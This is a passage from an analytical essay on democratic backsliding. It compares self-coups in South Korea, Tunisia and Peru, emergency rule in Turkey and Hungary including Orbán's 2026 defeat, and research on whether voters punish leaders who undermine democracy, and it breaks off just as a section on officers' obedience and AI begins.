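In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition. Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the appeal judges will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsified the proclamation to hide this and used his guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds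 prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

He is also appealing a thirty-year sentence for sending drones over North Korea in October 2024. Prosecutors said he wanted to raise tensions to create a reason for martial law. If that is true, he prepared his attempt by manufacturing an emergency rather than by weakening the institutions that could stop him.

The trials also raised the question of whether Yoon's cabinet could have stopped him. The constitution requires the cabinet to discuss martial law before it is declared. Yoon called in eleven members shortly before he went on television and, according to several of them, only told them what he had decided. A trial court sentenced Han, the former prime minister, to 23 years in prison, partly because it thought he had a duty to stop the declaration. An appeal court reduced this to 15 years, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of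 the conviction by nine votes to three. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority thought that a cabinet meeting could not have restrained Yoon. Some leaders of the governing Democratic Party threatened to impeach the chief justice in response, according to WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. A failed seizure of power can therefore lead to new pressure on judges, in this case from the side that defended democracy.

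### One missing check, and the limits of four cases

A ruler can take office with checks already missing. Saied had been president for less than two years when he seized power in Tunisia. He had helped to keep the constitutional court from forming, but most of the delay happened before he was elected. A ruler's calculation about whether to seize power depends on which checks work on the day he acts, however they became weak. But looking only at a ruler's record can miss warning signs. In Tunisia, the most important one was that several parties had failed to create the court.

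The design of emergency powers also seems to have mattered. South Korea's constitution let the legislature end martial law in a single vote, while Tunisia's left the decision to end emergency measures to a court. The Tunisian deputies who eventually voted against Saied's measures therefore had no constitutional power to end them. Still, a vote alone would not have been enough in Peru in 1992, when soldiers obeyed the president and the public supported him.

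Pion-Berlin and colleagues think the army's support determines whether a self-coup succeeds. Among the democracies they studied, every self-coup that succeeded had military support, and every one that failed lacked it, except in El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele brought soldiers into the legislature in February 2020 but backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The four attempts in this section fit their claim fairly well. But soldiers may also abandon a president because he is already losing. In Ecuador in 2005, the army withdrew its support from President Lucio Gutiérrez after Congress had voted to depose him. South Korea's troops followed orders to surround the Assembly but were then reluctant to attack the people in their way, so it is hard to say whether the army stopped Yoon or the members and crowds did.

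In these cases, the president's popularity predicts the result as well as the army's support does. Fujimori and Saied, who succeeded, were popular when they acted, while Castillo and Yoon, who failed, were not. Officers may consider a president's popularity when deciding whether to obey, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Even five factors, each either present or absent, give 32 possible combinations, and these cases can cover at most four.

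The two successes and two failures also can't be used to estimate how often such attempts work, since they were picked to include both. They don't show how rarely presidents facing intact courts and legislatures try at all, which would better test the argument that intact checks deter attempts. South Korea had been a democracy for 37 years when Yoon made his declaration, and nobody can tell from his attempt how many earlier presidents considered one and decided it would fail.

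## Emergency decrees after years of erosion in Turkey and Hungary

Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted six hours, but Turkey's state of emergency lasted two years, and Hungary's government held emergency powers for most of the time between March 2020 and the spring of 2026. In both Turkey and Hungary, the governing party had spent years weakening the courts before it declared an emergency. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who has led Turkey since 2003, is still in power, and his strongest rival is in prison. Hungary's Viktor Orbán, however, lost an election in April 2026 and conceded.

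### Turkey's judges before the coup attempt

In September 2010, 58% of Turkish voters approved constitutional amendments that enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 permanent judges to 17, with the president appointing 14 of them. The amendments also enlarged the council that appoints, promotes and disciplines judges from 7 members to 22, and let lower-court judges and prosecutors elect ten of them. This looked like a gain for judicial independence, since a small group of senior judges had dominated the old council. But candidates favoured by the justice ministry swept the first election. Many of them followed Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States whose movement was then allied with the government.

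The alliance collapsed in December 2013, when prosecutors opened a corruption investigation into ministers' sons and people close to Erdoğan, who called it a plot by Gülen's followers. In February 2014 parliament gave the justice minister power over the council's staff and inspectors. The Constitutional Court annulled much of that law in April, but the ruling was not retroactive, so the staff the minister had already replaced did not return. In October government-backed candidates won eight of the ten elected seats on the council. Another law that year created a small group of judges with sole power to decide on arrests and searches during investigations. Until a reform in 2021, a suspect could appeal against detention only to another member of the same group.

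Some checks still worked in the first half of 2016. In February the Constitutional Court ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the detention of two journalists had violated their rights, and Erdoğan said he did not respect the ruling. His party held 317 of the 550 seats in parliament, 13 short of the 330 it needed to put a constitutional amendment to a referendum, but it could win votes from other parties on some measures. In May, 376 deputies voted to lift the immunity of colleagues under investigation, a measure aimed mainly at the pro-Kurdish party. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, leader of the largest opposition party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), called it unconstitutional but said his party would support it.

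### Two years of decrees

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to overthrow Erdoğan. Aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died resisting the plotters before the attempt failed. Erdoğan blamed Gülen, who denied it, and called the uprising "a gift from God" because it gave him a reason to clean up the army. On 16 July the judges' council, whose election the government had won in 2014, suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so officials had probably prepared the lists earlier.

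The state of emergency began on 21 July, and parliament extended it seven times. The cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, issued 32 emergency decrees during this period. They dismissed more than 125,000 public employees, most of them by name in attached lists and without a hearing. The council separately dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors, at least a quarter of the total. A commission set up in 2017 to review the dismissals and closures eventually accepted about 18,000 of some 127,000 applications.

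Many of the decrees had little to do with the coup. One ended the staff votes that had helped choose university rectors and left the choice to the president. Another, issued two months before the 2017 referendum, removed the election board's power to punish private broadcasters for one-sided coverage.

The CHP asked the Constitutional Court to review two of the decrees. In 1991 the court had held that it could examine whether a decree really dealt with the emergency, even though the constitution barred challenges to emergency decrees. In October 2016 it abandoned that position and declared that it had no jurisdiction. The court could still have reviewed a decree as an ordinary law once parliament had approved it. Parliament was supposed to vote on each decree within thirty days, but it did not vote on most of them until early 2018.

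Court packing cannot easily explain this retreat, because most of the judges were the same ones who had defied Erdoğan in February. They had a respectable legal argument, since the constitution's wording supported them. But they had also seen police arrest two of their colleagues the day after the coup attempt, and the court itself had dismissed both in August. Their refusal in October is closer to the cost argument's model, in which a restrainer keeps quiet, than to a simple count of loyal appointments.

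The first three months of the emergency come close to meeting the definition of a decisive step. In that time, the court became unwilling to review decrees, every judge lost job security, and the government removed any officer it distrusted, a form of coup-proofing. Elections survived, however, and Erdoğan could still lose them for the next nine years.

### The presidential system

Erdoğan had wanted an executive presidency for years. In October 2016 Devlet Bahçeli, leader of a nationalist party that had opposed the idea, offered to let it go to the voters, and in January 339 deputies approved the amendments, nine more than necessary. By then police had jailed the leaders of the pro-Kurdish party and several of its other deputies. Their absence did not lower the number of votes needed, because the threshold was a share of all 550 seats, not of the deputies present as in the Reichstag.

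On 16 April 2017, 51.4% of voters in Turkey approved the constitutional amendments. During the count, the election board decided to accept ballots without the official stamp, which the law treated as invalid. The opposition said there were enough of these ballots to change the result, and nobody has been able to confirm or rule this out.

Turkey's 2017 constitutional amendments abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval, issue decrees on executive matters and remain leader of his party. They also cut the judges' council to 13 members. The president appoints four, parliament elects seven, and the justice minister and his deputy hold the other two seats. Erdoğan won the first election under the new system in June 2018, a few weeks before the state of emergency ended. A law passed that July kept some emergency powers, including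 the power to dismiss public servants, for three more years.

The change more plausibly became permanent with the 2017 referendum than with the decrees. A president can withdraw a decree, but undoing the 2017 amendments needs at least 360 of the 600 seats in today's enlarged parliament and then another referendum. Yet the decrees shaped the conditions of the 2017 vote, and Bahçeli changed his mind three months after the coup attempt, so choosing one as the decisive step and calling the other an increment would be artificial.

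### The case against Istanbul's mayor

In March 2019 Ekrem İmamoğlu of the CHP won the Istanbul mayoral election by about 13,000 votes. The election board annulled the result, and he won the June rerun by about 800,000. Erdoğan was re-elected president in 2023, but in the local elections of March 2024 the CHP finished ahead of his party nationwide.

On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree that İmamoğlu needed to run for president. Police detained him the next day, and on 23 March, as his party voted to nominate him for president, a judge jailed him pending trial. *Former Istanbul mayor’s trial adjourned amid 8 releases*, in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, reports that he is one of 436 defendants in a corruption case. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a criminal organisation and want a prison sentence of between 828 and 2,352 years. The court has adjourned until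 4 January 2027 so that prosecutors can prepare their closing arguments. He denies the charges and calls the case political. He is also on trial for allegedly forging his diploma and for alleged espionage, for which prosecutors want 15 to 20 years in prison and a political ban, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage e case*.

In May 2026 an Ankara appeals court annulled the 2023 congress at which the CHP had replaced Kılıçdaroğlu with Özgür Özel, and restored Kılıçdaroğlu as leader. The court accepted allegations that delegates had received money and jobs for their votes. A lower court had dismissed the same lawsuit in October 2025 because the party had since re-elected Özel, as Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu* notes. Erdoğan's party denied any interference and blamed the CHP's internal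 quarrels, while Özel called the ruling a "judicial coup", according to The Media Line's *Court Ruling Throws Turkey’s Main Opposition Into Leadership Crisis*. Özel and 90 other deputies left to found the New Party, Azadlıq Radiosu's *Özgür Özəl və CHP-dən 90 deputat istefa verib* reported. The ruling resembles the Nicaraguan Supreme Court's 2016 action against that country's main opposition party, though in Turkey most of the deputies kept their seats and formed a new party.

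No state of emergency was in force when any of this happened, and the judge who jailed İmamoğlu belonged to the group created in 2014, two years before the coup attempt. The other changes owe more to the emergency. The president has appointed every university rector since the 2016 decree, and the council that decides judges' careers dates from the 2017 amendments. The decrees therefore sped up the erosion more than they replaced it, and the steps against the opposition still took another seven years. The next presidential election is due in 2028, and the opposition can nominate someone else. If courts remove that candidate too, historians may see March 2025 as the decisive step.

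### Hungary's two thirds and the act without an end date

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in April 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone. That July it used this majority to repeal a rule requiring four fifths of deputies to agree on how to write a new constitution. It then wrote one, which took effect in 2012. Fidesz changed the nomination rules so that it could choose Constitutional Court judges without opposition support, barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws, and enlarged it from 11 judges to 15. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges.

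Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them within a year. The Constitutional Court annulled the change in July 2012, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it in November. As in Turkey in 2014, the rulings came too late. The government had already filled many of the senior posts, and judges who returned often did not get them back.

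On 30 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hungary's parliament passed an act that let the government rule by decree for as long as the "state of danger" lasted. Normally such decrees lapse after 15 days unless parliament extends them. The act removed that limit in advance, set no end date, suspended by-elections and referendums, and made it a crime to spread falsehoods that hindered the response to the pandemic. Critics compared it with the German Enabling Act. The opposition had offered to support the act if it included a time limit.

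Comparing Hungary's 2020 emergency act to the Enabling Act overstates what the Hungarian act did. Hitler needed the Enabling Act because his coalition could not change the constitution without the Centre Party. Fidesz had 133 of 199 seats and could already pass any law or constitutional amendment. Parliament could withdraw the authorisation at any time, but only with the votes of that same majority. The act let Orbán govern faster and with less debate, but gave him little power he did not already have. He gave up the authorisation in June, after eleven weeks.

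Orbán's government returned to emergency rule in November 2020, declaring a state of danger that lasted until 2022. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the next day, citing the war in Ukraine, and the Fidesz majority kept extending it. Ministers also used emergency decrees for ordinary politics. A 2020 decree took business tax revenue from Göd, an opposition-run town with a large Samsung factory, and gave it to the Fidesz-led county. A 2022 decree sharply limited teachers' strikes.

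| | Turkey, 2016–18 | Hungary, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Failed coup | Pandemic, then war in Ukraine |
| Governing party's share of seats | 58% | 67% |
| Could it amend the constitution alone? | No | Yes |
| Court review of decrees | Court refused | Possible, by judges Fidesz had chosen |
| Dismissals by decree | Over 125,000 | Nothing comparable |

Emergency powers strengthened the ruler most in Turkey, where Erdoğan still lacked some of the control he wanted. They added fairly little in Hungary, because Orbán had already made his largest gains in power, by lawful means, in 2010 and 2011.

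### The election of 12 April 2026

Péter Magyar, a lawyer who had spent two decades inside Fidesz, broke with it in 2024 and took over a small party called Tisza. On 12 April 2026, Tisza won 53% of the vote to Fidesz's 38%, on a record turnout of 79.5%, according to preliminary figures in PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Those figures gave Tisza 138 of the 199 seats. The final count gave it 71%, or about 141.

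Orbán's own electoral rules made Magyar's victory so large. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters while some in cities had up to 90,000, so whoever carried the countryside won a far larger share of seats than of votes. Magyar spent two years campaigning in the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day, and won 93 of the 106 districts, compared with Orbán's 88 in 2022. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, points out that the two results nearly mirror each other. Fidesz turned 54% of the vote into 68% of the seats in 2022, and Tisza turned the same share into 70%.

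Under a purely proportional system, 54% of the vote would have given Tisza about 110 seats, a comfortable majority but 23 short of two thirds. Magyar would then have faced a Fidesz-appointed president until 2029, a Fidesz-chosen court, and dozens of laws he could not change. Poland's government has faced similar obstacles since 2023.

Orbán congratulated Magyar on election night, and the new government took office thirty days later. *Elections in Hungary*, by the Polish research institute OSW, concluded that the size of the defeat left little room to challenge the result or obstruct the transfer of power. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what Orbán would have done if he had lost narrowly.

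### Why Erdoğan stayed and Orbán left

The coup attempt is the most obvious difference between Turkey and Hungary. It frightened judges, justified a purge of the army and probably won Erdoğan the nationalist votes he needed for the presidential system. Nothing in Hungary, including the pandemic, could have made mass dismissals or arrests look like self-defence. But the coup attempt explains the pace of Turkey's erosion better than its direction. The government had already won control of the judges' council and stripped deputies of immunity before July 2016, and it moved against İmamoğlu almost nine years later.

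The European Union restrained Orbán mainly by protecting his opponent Magyar from prosecution and by freezing Hungary's funds. Magyar sat in the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity when a Hungarian prosecutor wanted to charge him with throwing someone's phone into the Danube, as Scheppele recounts. İmamoğlu had no such protection. The EU had also frozen about €18 billion by OSW's estimate, and Magyar could promise to get it back. The EU did less to defend the courts, since its judges ruled too late in 2012 and it went on paying Hungary large subsidies for years. Turkey has been a candidate for membership since 1999, but its talks had stalled by the time of the emergency, so Erdoğan had much less to lose.

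Control of the army explains little about how Erdoğan or Orbán treated his rivals. Turkish police, prosecutors and judges removed opposition mayors without the army. The army purge after 2016 would matter if Erdoğan lost an election and refused to leave office. Hungary's soldiers never had to decide whether to support a defeated leader, because Orbán conceded.

Both countries held competitive elections, so electoral competition cannot fully explain their different outcomes either. Végh (2026) stresses in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that Fidesz lost within the system it had designed to stay in power. Erdoğan also lost Istanbul under his own rules. The two leaders responded differently to a dangerous opponent. Orbán's agents infiltrated Magyar's campaign, according to Scheppele, and the press Orbán controlled attacked Magyar daily, but nobody kept Magyar off the ballot.

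One reason may be that Orbán expected defeat to do him less harm. His allies held the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service and a Budget Council whose veto could bring about an early election. After an ordinary defeat he could have waited in opposition while they obstructed the winner. In Turkey's presidential system the winner controls nearly all of these institutions at once, and prosecutors had already investigated Erdoğan's circle in 2013, so Erdoğan had more to fear from waiting than Orbán did. This is conjecture, and it would be weaker if Orbán had expected to win until the last weeks. It does suggest that entrenchment can make a ruler more willing to accept an election, so long as it protects him after a defeat.

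### What the new majority undid, and how

That protection lasted about three months. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which barred Orbán, who had served twenty. On 13 July it passed the 17th amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the government accused of approving Orbán's attacks on checks and balances.

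*Magyar's first 100 days in office* (OSW, 2026) lists the other changes. The constitutional amendment restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws and let its judges elect their own president again. It also shortened their terms from twelve years to nine and brought back an age limit of 70, which removed four of the fifteen judges. The amendment abolished the Budget Council's veto, reduced the number of subjects that need a two-thirds vote, and created an office to recover public assets. From the next election, it limited deputies to twelve years in parliament, including past service. Separately from the amendment, the government replaced the managers of the public broadcaster and suspended its news for several days.

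Sulyok had five days to sign the constitutional change that removed him from office. Tisza had threatened to impeach him if he refused. He signed hours before the deadline while stating his objections, according to Népszava's *Az Európai Bizottság figyeli Magyarország tevékenységét a jogállamiság helyreállítására*, and left office on 19 July. Parliament chose András Baka to succeed him. Baka had been president of Hungary's Supreme Court until Orbán's majority cut his term short in 2011, also by rewriting the constitution.

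Fidesz objects that Tisza wrote these rules to target particular people and applied them retroactively. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Fidesz, reports that the twelve-year limit affects half of the deputies in the two opposition groups and none of Tisza's. Tisza first entered parliament in 2026, so its newcomers cannot reach the limit before 2038. Infostart's *amit a Tisza Párt tett, az objektív mérce szerint nem védhető* (2026) explains that Fidesz politicians count five removed judges instead of four because they include Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz deputy who lost his seat under a separate rule about past service in parliament. They also argue that parliament could have impeached Sulyok if he had broken the law.

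The strongest objections are to the limits on prime ministers and deputies. Voters who want Orbán back can no longer choose him, and OSW calls the limit on deputies unprecedented in Europe. The objections to the Constitutional Court changes are weaker, because these brought back rules from before 2012 and gave the remaining judges, most of whom Fidesz chose, more power over the new government. But Tisza also used an age limit to remove sitting judges, as Fidesz had done, and can fill the vacancies alone with its two-thirds majority. Sadurski describes the approach as fighting fire with fire and leaves open whether it will be good for Hungarian democracy.

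In May, Sulyok asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion. According to Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026), the commission dropped the urgent procedure and now expects to adopt the opinion on 11 or 12 December, almost five months after Sulyok left office. The opinion will not be binding. Fakti's *Péter Magyar begins new Hungarian Constitution* (2026) reports that the government has begun drafting a new constitution and plans a referendum on it in the summer of 2027. The government has also promised to change the electoral system. Until it does, any party that wins a little over half the vote can expect enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone.

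## Whether voters punish leaders who weaken democracy

Leaders who weaken courts and legislatures often keep winning elections, even in countries where large majorities tell pollsters they support democracy. Hungarians re-elected Orbán three times before they voted him out in April 2026. The best-known explanation comes from *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), in which Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, argued that voters in polarized countries will give up some democracy to see their own side win.

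### The price of switching sides

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, turned the argument into a model of how a person votes. Everyone in the model prefers a candidate who respects democracy, other things being equal. Each voter also has a favourite policy and likes a candidate less the further his platform is from it. With a single policy issue, her score for a candidate is

score = −α(x − p)² − δM

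where x is her favourite policy, p is the candidate's platform and α is how much she cares about the issue. M is how undemocratic the candidate's position is, and δ is how much she cares about democracy. She votes for the candidate with the higher score.

Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, α is 1 and δ is 4. A voter at 5.8 must choose between a leader who has just attacked the courts (M = 1) and a challenger who has attacked nothing (M = 0).

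| Platforms | Her score for the leader | Her score for the challenger | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at 6, challenger at 4 | −0.04 − 4 = −4.04 | −3.24 | Challenger |
| Leader at 7, challenger at 3 | −1.44 − 4 = −5.44 | −7.84 | Leader |

Her views about policy and democracy are the same in both rows. When the parties move apart, she likes both candidates less, but the challenger becomes so unattractive to her that she forgives the incumbent's attack on the courts.

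The leader loses the voters just on his side of the midpoint between the two platforms, in a band of width δM/(2α × the distance between the platforms). In the first row the width is 4/(2 × 2) = 1, so he loses everyone between 5 and 6. In the second it is 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5, so he loses only those between 5 and 5.5. If 56 of 100 voters are on his side of the midpoint, and ten of them are evenly spread between 5 and 6, he gets 46 votes and loses in the first case, but gets 51 and wins in the second.

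The band halves if voters care twice as much about policy or if the platforms are twice as far apart. Few voters are in the band if most are near the ends of the scale. The band widens when the challenger resembles the leader, which may partly explain why Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, won over so many of the party's voters.

### Choosing between imaginary candidates

Graham and Svolik tested the model on a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent saw 16 pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and policies.

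In seven of the pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position. For example, he might want to reduce the number of polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or say that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. His opponent had a harmless entry instead, such as service on a committee that set the legislature's timetable. Since everything else varied at random, the difference in votes shows how much support he lost by holding the undemocratic position.

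It cut his share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of nearly a quarter of his support. But many of the random contests were unrealistic. Some, for instance, placed the Republican to the left of the Democrat. Graham and Svolik therefore removed the least realistic contests in stages.

| Contests counted | Vote share lost (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
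| Only Democrat against Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| Also, the two candidates' policies differ | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| Also, the Republican is to the right on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The decline down the table fits the model, since each restriction makes the candidates more different. The 3.5-point figure comes closest to a real American election but is also the least certain, as the true loss could be anywhere from zero to nearly ten points.

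Party loyalty explains much of the leniency. When their own party's candidate held an undemocratic position, only about 13% of respondents who would otherwise have supported him switched to the other party. Independents who leaned towards a party deserted its undemocratic candidates in large enough numbers to defeat them, but most strong partisans did not. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own party's candidates.

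When a candidate loses 3.5 percentage points of the vote to his opponent, his lead shrinks by seven points. About 5% of US House seats had margins that small in 2016, and about 15% did in 2018. Graham and Svolik conclude that in most districts a candidate of the majority party could openly break a democratic principle and still win.

Voters punished some attacks on democracy more than others. Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists for accusing the governor of misconduct without revealing their sources lost 16 points, and those who wanted to ignore court rulings lost 14. Ruling by executive order when the other party would not cooperate, banning rallies, and drawing districts to gain two extra seats each reduced a candidate's support by between 10 and 11 points. A conviction for underpaying taxes and reports of extramarital affairs each reduced support more than any of these.

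The list did not include court packing, but the penalty for ignoring rulings suggests why leaders do it. A leader whose own judges approve his actions, as Maduro's did, never has to defy a court in public. The early stage of erosion may therefore reduce both the votes a leader loses over later steps and the legal risk of taking them.

### Whether stated choices predict votes

Survey respondents give up nothing by their answers, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a Guardian reporter who had repeatedly asked him about health care. Officials had already received more than 92% of the postal ballots, so nearly all postal voters had chosen without knowing about the assault, while people who voted on election day could have heard about it.

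The researchers compared how the Republican share had changed since November 2016 among postal and election-day voters, using 87 precincts in the five counties that counted the two groups' ballots separately. The share fell by about 4.8 points among postal voters, and by 3.6 points more than that among election-day voters. This extra loss was largest in politically mixed precincts and faded in strongly Republican ones. Gianforte won by 50.2% to 44.1%.

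Gianforte's extra loss is very close to the 3.5 points from the most realistic contests in the survey. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the survey figure is imprecise. A candidate who hits a reporter has also shown a bad temper, which voters may dislike for reasons unrelated to press freedom. And the survey penalty for wanting to prosecute journalists, averaged over all pairings, was more than four times as large as Gianforte's extra loss. Stated choices seem to predict votes only when party and policy influence people in the survey as much as they do in a real election.

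The survey may overstate how much voters punish undemocratic positions, because everyone read about the position moments before choosing, whereas in an election many people never hear about it. It may also understate punishment, because in an election the opposition can campaign on an attack on democracy for months, and a disappointed supporter can stay at home. Abstaining is a weaker punishment than switching, since it reduces the leader's margin by one vote instead of two, but it is easier for a loyal partisan.

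General questions about democracy are much worse guides to how people will vote. For example, more than 85% of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. In an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik said that "we are badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy.

Elections that leaders lose are also hard to interpret. Voters have removed several governments that weakened democracy, but they may have been angry about prices or corruption. To measure the punishment, a researcher would need to know how many votes the government would have won if it had left the courts alone. Montana's postal ballots let researchers answer that kind of question unusually well, but few national elections provide similar evidence.

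### Seeing an attack as democratic

In Svolik's account, voters know that their candidate is breaking the rules and support him anyway. Krishnarajan argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* (2022) that many of them do not see a breach. He surveyed about 3,300 Americans in October and November 2020, and each read four short descriptions of something a senator had done or proposed. Some senators behaved normally, for example by proposing to admit fewer immigrants. Others combined the same policy with an attack on democracy, such as a ban on public protests by activists who disagreed. Respondents then said whether the senator's behavior made the country more or less democratic.

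Among left-wing respondents, 62% thought an undemocratic act by a right-wing senator was highly undemocratic, but only 36% thought so when the senator was left-wing. Among right-wing respondents, 51% said the same of a left-wing senator's act and 27% of a right-wing senator's. Krishnarajan estimates that two thirds of respondents rated an undemocratic act that advanced their own policies as no worse for democracy than ordinary behaviour that advanced the opposite policies.

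Graham and Svolik, by contrast, found that most of their respondents could correctly identify undemocratic practices. Both findings can be true, because Graham and Svolik asked about the practices some weeks before their experiment, without attaching them to a policy the respondent wanted. People may know the rules in general but overlook a breach that helps their side. When Krishnarajan's respondents explained their answers, those who judged by their politics wrote more about immigration, taxes and the country, and less about speech, protest and voting.

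He repeated the main parts of the survey in 22 democracies in February 2021, with more than 28,000 respondents, and found the same bias in most of them. It was more common in countries where democracy had recently declined. Biased voters might allow erosion to happen, or erosion might lead people to judge democracy from their party's point of view. One round of surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

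How to stop a leader who weakens democracy depends on why voters support that leader. If voters knowingly accept the damage in return for policies they want, a challenger can win them over by moving closer to them on policy. If they don't recognise the damage, they need someone they trust to point it out, such as an independent judge or a respected member of the leader's own party, though such people are among those removed as democracy erodes.

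### Less hostility, the same view of democracy

Polarization can also mean dislike of the other party's supporters, which political scientists call affective polarization. Many have assumed that reducing it would make people defend democracy. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (2023), Broockman, Kalla and Westwood tested this in five experiments with 12,341 participants.

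In four of the experiments, participants played a game in which another player could send them money. They believed that this player supported the opposing party and had based the decision of how much to trust them largely on their politics. Some received a generous sum in each of three rounds and others received nothing. Those who received money felt much warmer towards the other party. Broockman and colleagues compare the change to undoing three decades of growing hostility, but it had no effect on support for democratic norms. The experiments measured only immediate effects and were better at reducing hostility than at increasing it.

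Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, ran a much larger test. They chose 25 treatments from 252 ideas submitted by academics and activists, and tested them on 32,059 Americans. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan hostility, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, by at most 5.8 points on a 100-point scale.

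The treatments that reduced hostility were often different from those that reduced support for undemocratic practices. Stories about likeable people on the other side reduced hostility. Telling people that few of their opponents supported undemocratic acts was one of the best ways to reduce support for such acts. Alia Braley and her colleagues suggest why in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. They think people vote for leaders who weaken democracy partly because they expect the other side to weaken it first.

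Yet the treatments that reduced hostility also tended to make people less willing to vote for an undemocratic candidate of their own party. This fits Svolik's model, in which someone who dislikes the other party less gives up less by voting for it, even if her opinion of gerrymandering hasn't changed. Among people who received no treatment, average support was 26.5 out of 100 for undemocratic practices and 52.5 for undemocratic candidates. The experiments on norms may therefore have measured the attitude that matters less to how people vote.

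A 2026 study in nine democracies reached a more worrying conclusion about hostility. Researchers told some participants that people across political divides often have a lot in common, then asked them to name three similarities. According to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, the exercise reduced hostility by 3 to 10 points out of 100 and increased support for democratic principles. It had no effect in the United States, where most earlier experiments took place. But thinking about similarities may also change what people believe their opponents want, so corrected beliefs may explain the gain in democratic support as much as warmer feelings do.

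### Weak punishment before and during a seizure of power

A leader who is still eroding democracy needs enough votes to win the next election. Suppose he loses 3.5 points by taking over the electoral commission because some supporters object, but gains 4 points from the new commission's rules. He is now half a point ahead, so he can offend a few more people the next time. The penalty still matters in a close contest. Erdoğan's presidential system passed with 51.4% of the vote in 2017 and would have failed if 1.5% of voters had changed sides.

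The model also shows why a leader would spread out his attacks on democracy. In the example with platforms at 6 and 4, one attack drives away the voters between 5 and 6. Three attacks at once make M equal to 3, which drives away everyone between 5 and 8. If each unit of the scale contains ten voters, he loses thirty instead of ten. If he carries out the same three attacks over three terms, and voters judge each one separately, as Haggard and Kaufman suggest, he may lose only ten each time, possibly the same ten.

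By this logic, a sudden seizure of power should provoke much more opposition than the steps before it. Graham and Svolik deliberately tested small violations of the kind that occur in American states, so their results can't confirm this. Krishnarajan's results point the other way, since left and right disagreed more about serious violations than about minor ones. But even his serious cases were only proposals by a senator, which are far less extreme than soldiers surrounding a parliament.

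Facing soldiers to resist a seizure of power is also far more dangerous than voting for another candidate, so many people who would switch their vote will stay at home. But a crowd does not need to be a majority, and it can consist entirely of people who never supported the leader. His own voters matter because legislators and officers watch how they react. A member of the president's party will find it easier to vote to impeach him if the party's voters have turned against him too.

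A leader can therefore misjudge his position if he relies on how little voters punished him earlier. If voters reacted mildly to ten small steps, he can infer that few supporters would leave him over another small step, but he learns little about how the public would respond if he closed parliament.

A seizure of power can also win public support without polarized parties. Fujimori and Saied both had wide support when they closed their legislatures, though neither had a strong party behind him. Krishnarajan surveyed Tunisians five months before Saied suspended parliament, and Tunisia was one of the few countries where the survey found no significant bias among right-wing respondents. In Svolik's terms, a president who seems able to end hyperinflation or an epidemic offers people a benefit that outweighs the loss of democracy, even if they dislike no party in particular.

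## Whether soldiers and officials obey, and what AI in their place would change

Officers ordered to close a parliament may care how the public will react, but they usually care more about what other officers will do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh based his theory of why coups succeed or fail on this idea. He drew on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

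### Officers back the side they expect to win

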